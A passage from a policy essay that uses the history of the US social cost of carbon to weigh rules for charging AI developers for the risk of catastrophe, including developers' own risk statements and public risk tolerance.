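The first Trump administration cut the figure mainly by leaving out harm to foreigners. GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that this made the estimate about seven times lower. There was a serious argument for the change. Reason's *The Social Cost of Carbon Calculation Debate* quotes Ted Gayer, an economist at the Brookings Institution, on President Obama's plan to cut emissions from power plants. With the figure at $36 a tonne, the plan's climate benefits in 2030 came to $30 billion worldwide but only $2 billion to $7 billion for Americans. The EPA put the cost of compliance at $7.3 billion, so on climate benefits alone the plan was worthwhile only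 if harm to foreigners counted.

President Biden's officials restored the earlier method in 2021, and in 2023 the EPA produced its own estimates of $120, $190 and $340 at discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% (*EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*). The choice of rate changed the estimate almost threefold, while the EPA's three models of climate damage differed by less than 20%. Most of the change between governments therefore came from value judgments, such as how much foreigners and future generations should count.

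In 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, then told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the government no longer kept a common figure. He wrote that agencies should not convert emissions into money, even where court rulings oblige them to count emissions, because the uncertainties are "too great". If appeals courts held that a law required money values, agencies were to ask the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, which means declining to follow a ruling beyond the case it decided. The EPA also announced that it was revisiting its own figure.

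In February 2026, the agency went further and repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, 2026). E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* quotes the agency's explanation that the repeal is "a matter of statutory interpretation", an argument that a better estimate of climate harm would not have rebutted.

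### What publishing a range achieved

The range let an agency check whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs at all four values. If the rule passed even at $5, the argument over discount rates didn't matter. Agencies used the social cost of carbon in more than 150 regulatory actions. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the Department of Energy's use of it in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California threw out the repeal of a rule on wasted gas, partly because officials had counted only harm within the United States.

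The range did not cover the whole disagreement, though, because all four values counted harm worldwide, a choice the next administration reversed. The range was also too narrow. In 2010 the working group's upper value for 2020 emissions was $81, and by 2023 the EPA's central value for the same year was about twice that after adjusting for inflation.

Admitting uncertainty also gave opponents an argument. Clark cited uncertainty as the reason to stop putting a price on emissions. The EPA gave the same reason in January 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on deaths and illnesses from fine particles and ozone, according to Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. The agency wrote that its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It still counts what the rules cost industry, so the health benefits now count as zero in a comparison of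 dollars. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could have given a range, as it had before.

A regulator can publish a range such as $3.73 billion to $20 billion alongside a developer's bill, but it has to charge one figure within that range and defend the choice. The EPA's experience in 2023 shows how hard that can be. The EPA largely followed changes to the method that the National Academies had recommended in 2017, so independent advisers had set out the approach six years before anyone knew the result. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defends the result as the best available, though that institute had helped produce some of the research behind it. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that the EPA never showed how much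 each change had contributed to the increase.

That complaint is easy to prevent. An AI regulator could tell the developer that $2.86 billion of its $3.73 billion charge comes from one expert's answer. The following year, the regulator could show how much of any change in the charge came from revised estimates, from new panelists and from a new value for the loss.

### How the charging rules compare

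These ratings are judgments, which supporters of each rule would dispute.

| Charging rule | Easy to explain | Fixed in advance | Even treatment | Court review | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | strong | strong | mixed | strong | weak |
| Median | strong | strong | strong | mixed | mixed |
| Upper bound | strong | mixed | weak | mixed | weak |
| Ambiguity-averse figure | weak | mixed | mixed | weak | weak |
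| Flat fee, with no stated probability | strong | strong | mixed | mixed | strong |

Supporters of the mean can say that it counts every expert equally and that nuclear regulators and the carbon working group both used it. Sceptics will answer that equal weights don't give equal influence, because only panelists with high risk estimates can change the charge much. So it matters a great deal who controls the panel, and a government can appoint a different panel just as it can disband a working group.

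A regulator can defend the median as having the authority of a majority vote. But if the law requires the regulator to charge for expected harm, people at risk could sue on the grounds that a charge based on the median leaves out most of that harm. The geometric mean of odds has the same legal weakness and is harder to explain.

The case for charging on an upper bound rests on consent. An opinion article that Common Dreams published in autumn 2026 notes that the public bears the risk of catastrophe without having been asked, and supporters of an upper bound infer that doubt should count in the public's favour. The objection is that the charge would then depend on only one of the seven experts' estimates. A government elected by sceptics would probably abolish such a charge first. The working group published its 95th percentile beside a central value, and an upper bound seems easier to defend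 as an accompanying figure than as the basis for the charge.

An ambiguity-averse charge explicitly charges for disagreement among experts, which the mean ignores. But a developer's lawyer would ask why the regulator squared the losses instead of cubing them, and the regulator could cite only her own attitude to unknown odds. Choosing a discount rate takes a similar judgment, and that choice changed the social cost of carbon far more than the choice among the EPA's damage models did.

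People can accept a flat fee without accepting anyone else's forecast, which should appeal to those who think that no estimate is fit for policy. Opponents can still divide the fee by the loss and attack the implied probability. The Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear power is an encouraging precedent because it has lasted through every government since 1957, although Congress has changed its details. Outsiders would find it harder to check an insurer's premium, as insurers keep their pricing methods private.

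### Charging developers on their own figures

Some of the AI companies that would pay have said publicly that the danger is serious, which is a useful difference from climate change. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, he meant outcomes such as the collapse of social systems, threats to human existence or severe misuse, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic has since warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026. The company added that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

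A company that has written this could hardly argue in court that every probability above zero is arbitrary. The Common Dreams article argues that Congress should take the companies at their word and require licences, independent evaluation and insurance "scaled to plausible harms".

Converting these statements into a charge is harder, because Amodei's 25% has no end date. If it covers the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.39% a year, or $390 million a year on a $100 billion loss. If it covers ten years, it comes to 2.8%, or $2.8 billion a year. The 25% also covers the whole industry and several kinds of disaster. The passages Nolan quotes from the prospectus contain no probability.

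The prospectus is also less of an admission than it appears. *The State of AI*, a small news site, points out that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence until it had to do so in a legal document, and that the warnings had helped to set its brand apart. But shareholders usually sue over dangers that a company left out, and seldom over listed dangers that never happened, so a company's lawyers have good reason to include even remote ones.

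The larger problem is that a charge based on a developer's own statements would reward silence. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One tells the public that its model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and the other says nothing. The first would owe $1 billion and the second nothing. Developers already differ in how much they disclose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors among the 261 main pages of Anthropic's draft, against about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, though page counts don't measure candour very well. The charge would widen the gap in disclosure. It would also give companies a reason to stop employees such as Evan Hubinger from publishing their own estimates, and independent experts would know less as a result.

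If the regulator assigned developers that gave no risk estimate the highest figure any rival had stated, each developer would state a very low figure, and it would be almost impossible to prove that its managers privately believed a higher one. It seems better to use developers' statements as evidence that the risk is not zero and to set the charge by a rule that does not depend on whether a developer has given an estimate.

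Developers' statements could also help to define the catastrophe. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The proposal doesn't include a charge. If a regulator based one on the same events, Anthropic could not easily call the definitions arbitrary, though its rivals could.

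### When the president denies the risk

Truthout also quotes President Trump, who has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "Hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If his administration ran the charge, it would probably set the rate at zero or abandon the charge. It could use Clark's memo as a template. The memo lists eight sources of uncertainty in the price of carbon, including future economic growth and technological progress. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on both of those and on systems that nobody has built.

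Congress could set the charging rule, the value of the loss and the method for choosing the panel in a law, which is harder to undo than a working group. The law could also have a body outside the White House, such as the National Academies, appoint the panel. A later president would then need a majority in both houses to change the rule. The repeal of the EPA's finding on greenhouse gases shows why the wording matters. The agency argued that "air pollution" in the Clean Air Act means only pollution with local or regional effects. An AI law that named engineered epidemics, cyberattacks and loss of control would leave less room for that kind of argument than one that referred to "unreasonable risk". But the president in office would have to sign the law, or two thirds of each house would have to vote to override a veto.

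States could also choose the estimate. Quartz's *The US government won’t put a new price on carbon* reported in 2020 that eleven states used a social cost of carbon, and many of them, including California and New York, had kept the earlier federal values after the federal government dropped them. A state can charge only the developers under its jurisdiction, but California has more of them than any other state.

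### What the public believes and would accept

The public could also object that it does not share experts' fears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. If the event cost $100 billion, the industry would owe about $1.8 billion a year under the public's estimate and $4 billion under the experts'.

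That gap is small compared with the disagreements among experts. A regulator could use the public's estimate on the grounds that the public bears the risk, and developers would still owe a substantial sum. But the XPT's organisers found that the public's answers depend heavily on the format of the question, so developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over how the question is asked.

A probability doesn't show how much risk people will accept. People may think a disaster fairly unlikely and still want the government to prevent it. Truthout describes public support for regulating AI as overwhelming. A regulator would have to ask people directly what risk they would accept, preferably by comparing AI with dangers they already know.

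One starting point is the NRC's goal for people who live near reactors, which limits their risk from the reactor to 0.1% of their risk of dying in an accident. Accidents kill about 200,000 Americans a year, or one in 1,700, so the limit is about one in 1.7 million a year. LEAP's 2% forecast for slow progress implies a yearly risk of about one in 37,000 per person of dying in an AI catastrophe, more than forty times the nuclear limit. Under rapid progress, the risk is more than two hundred times the limit.

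People might reasonably accept more risk from AI than from a reactor if they expected AI to cure diseases or raise their incomes. A useful survey would therefore describe both the benefits and the danger, and ask how much of each benefit people would give up to cut the risk to a tenth. Their answers would help the regulator value the loss, but she would still need a rule for choosing the probability.
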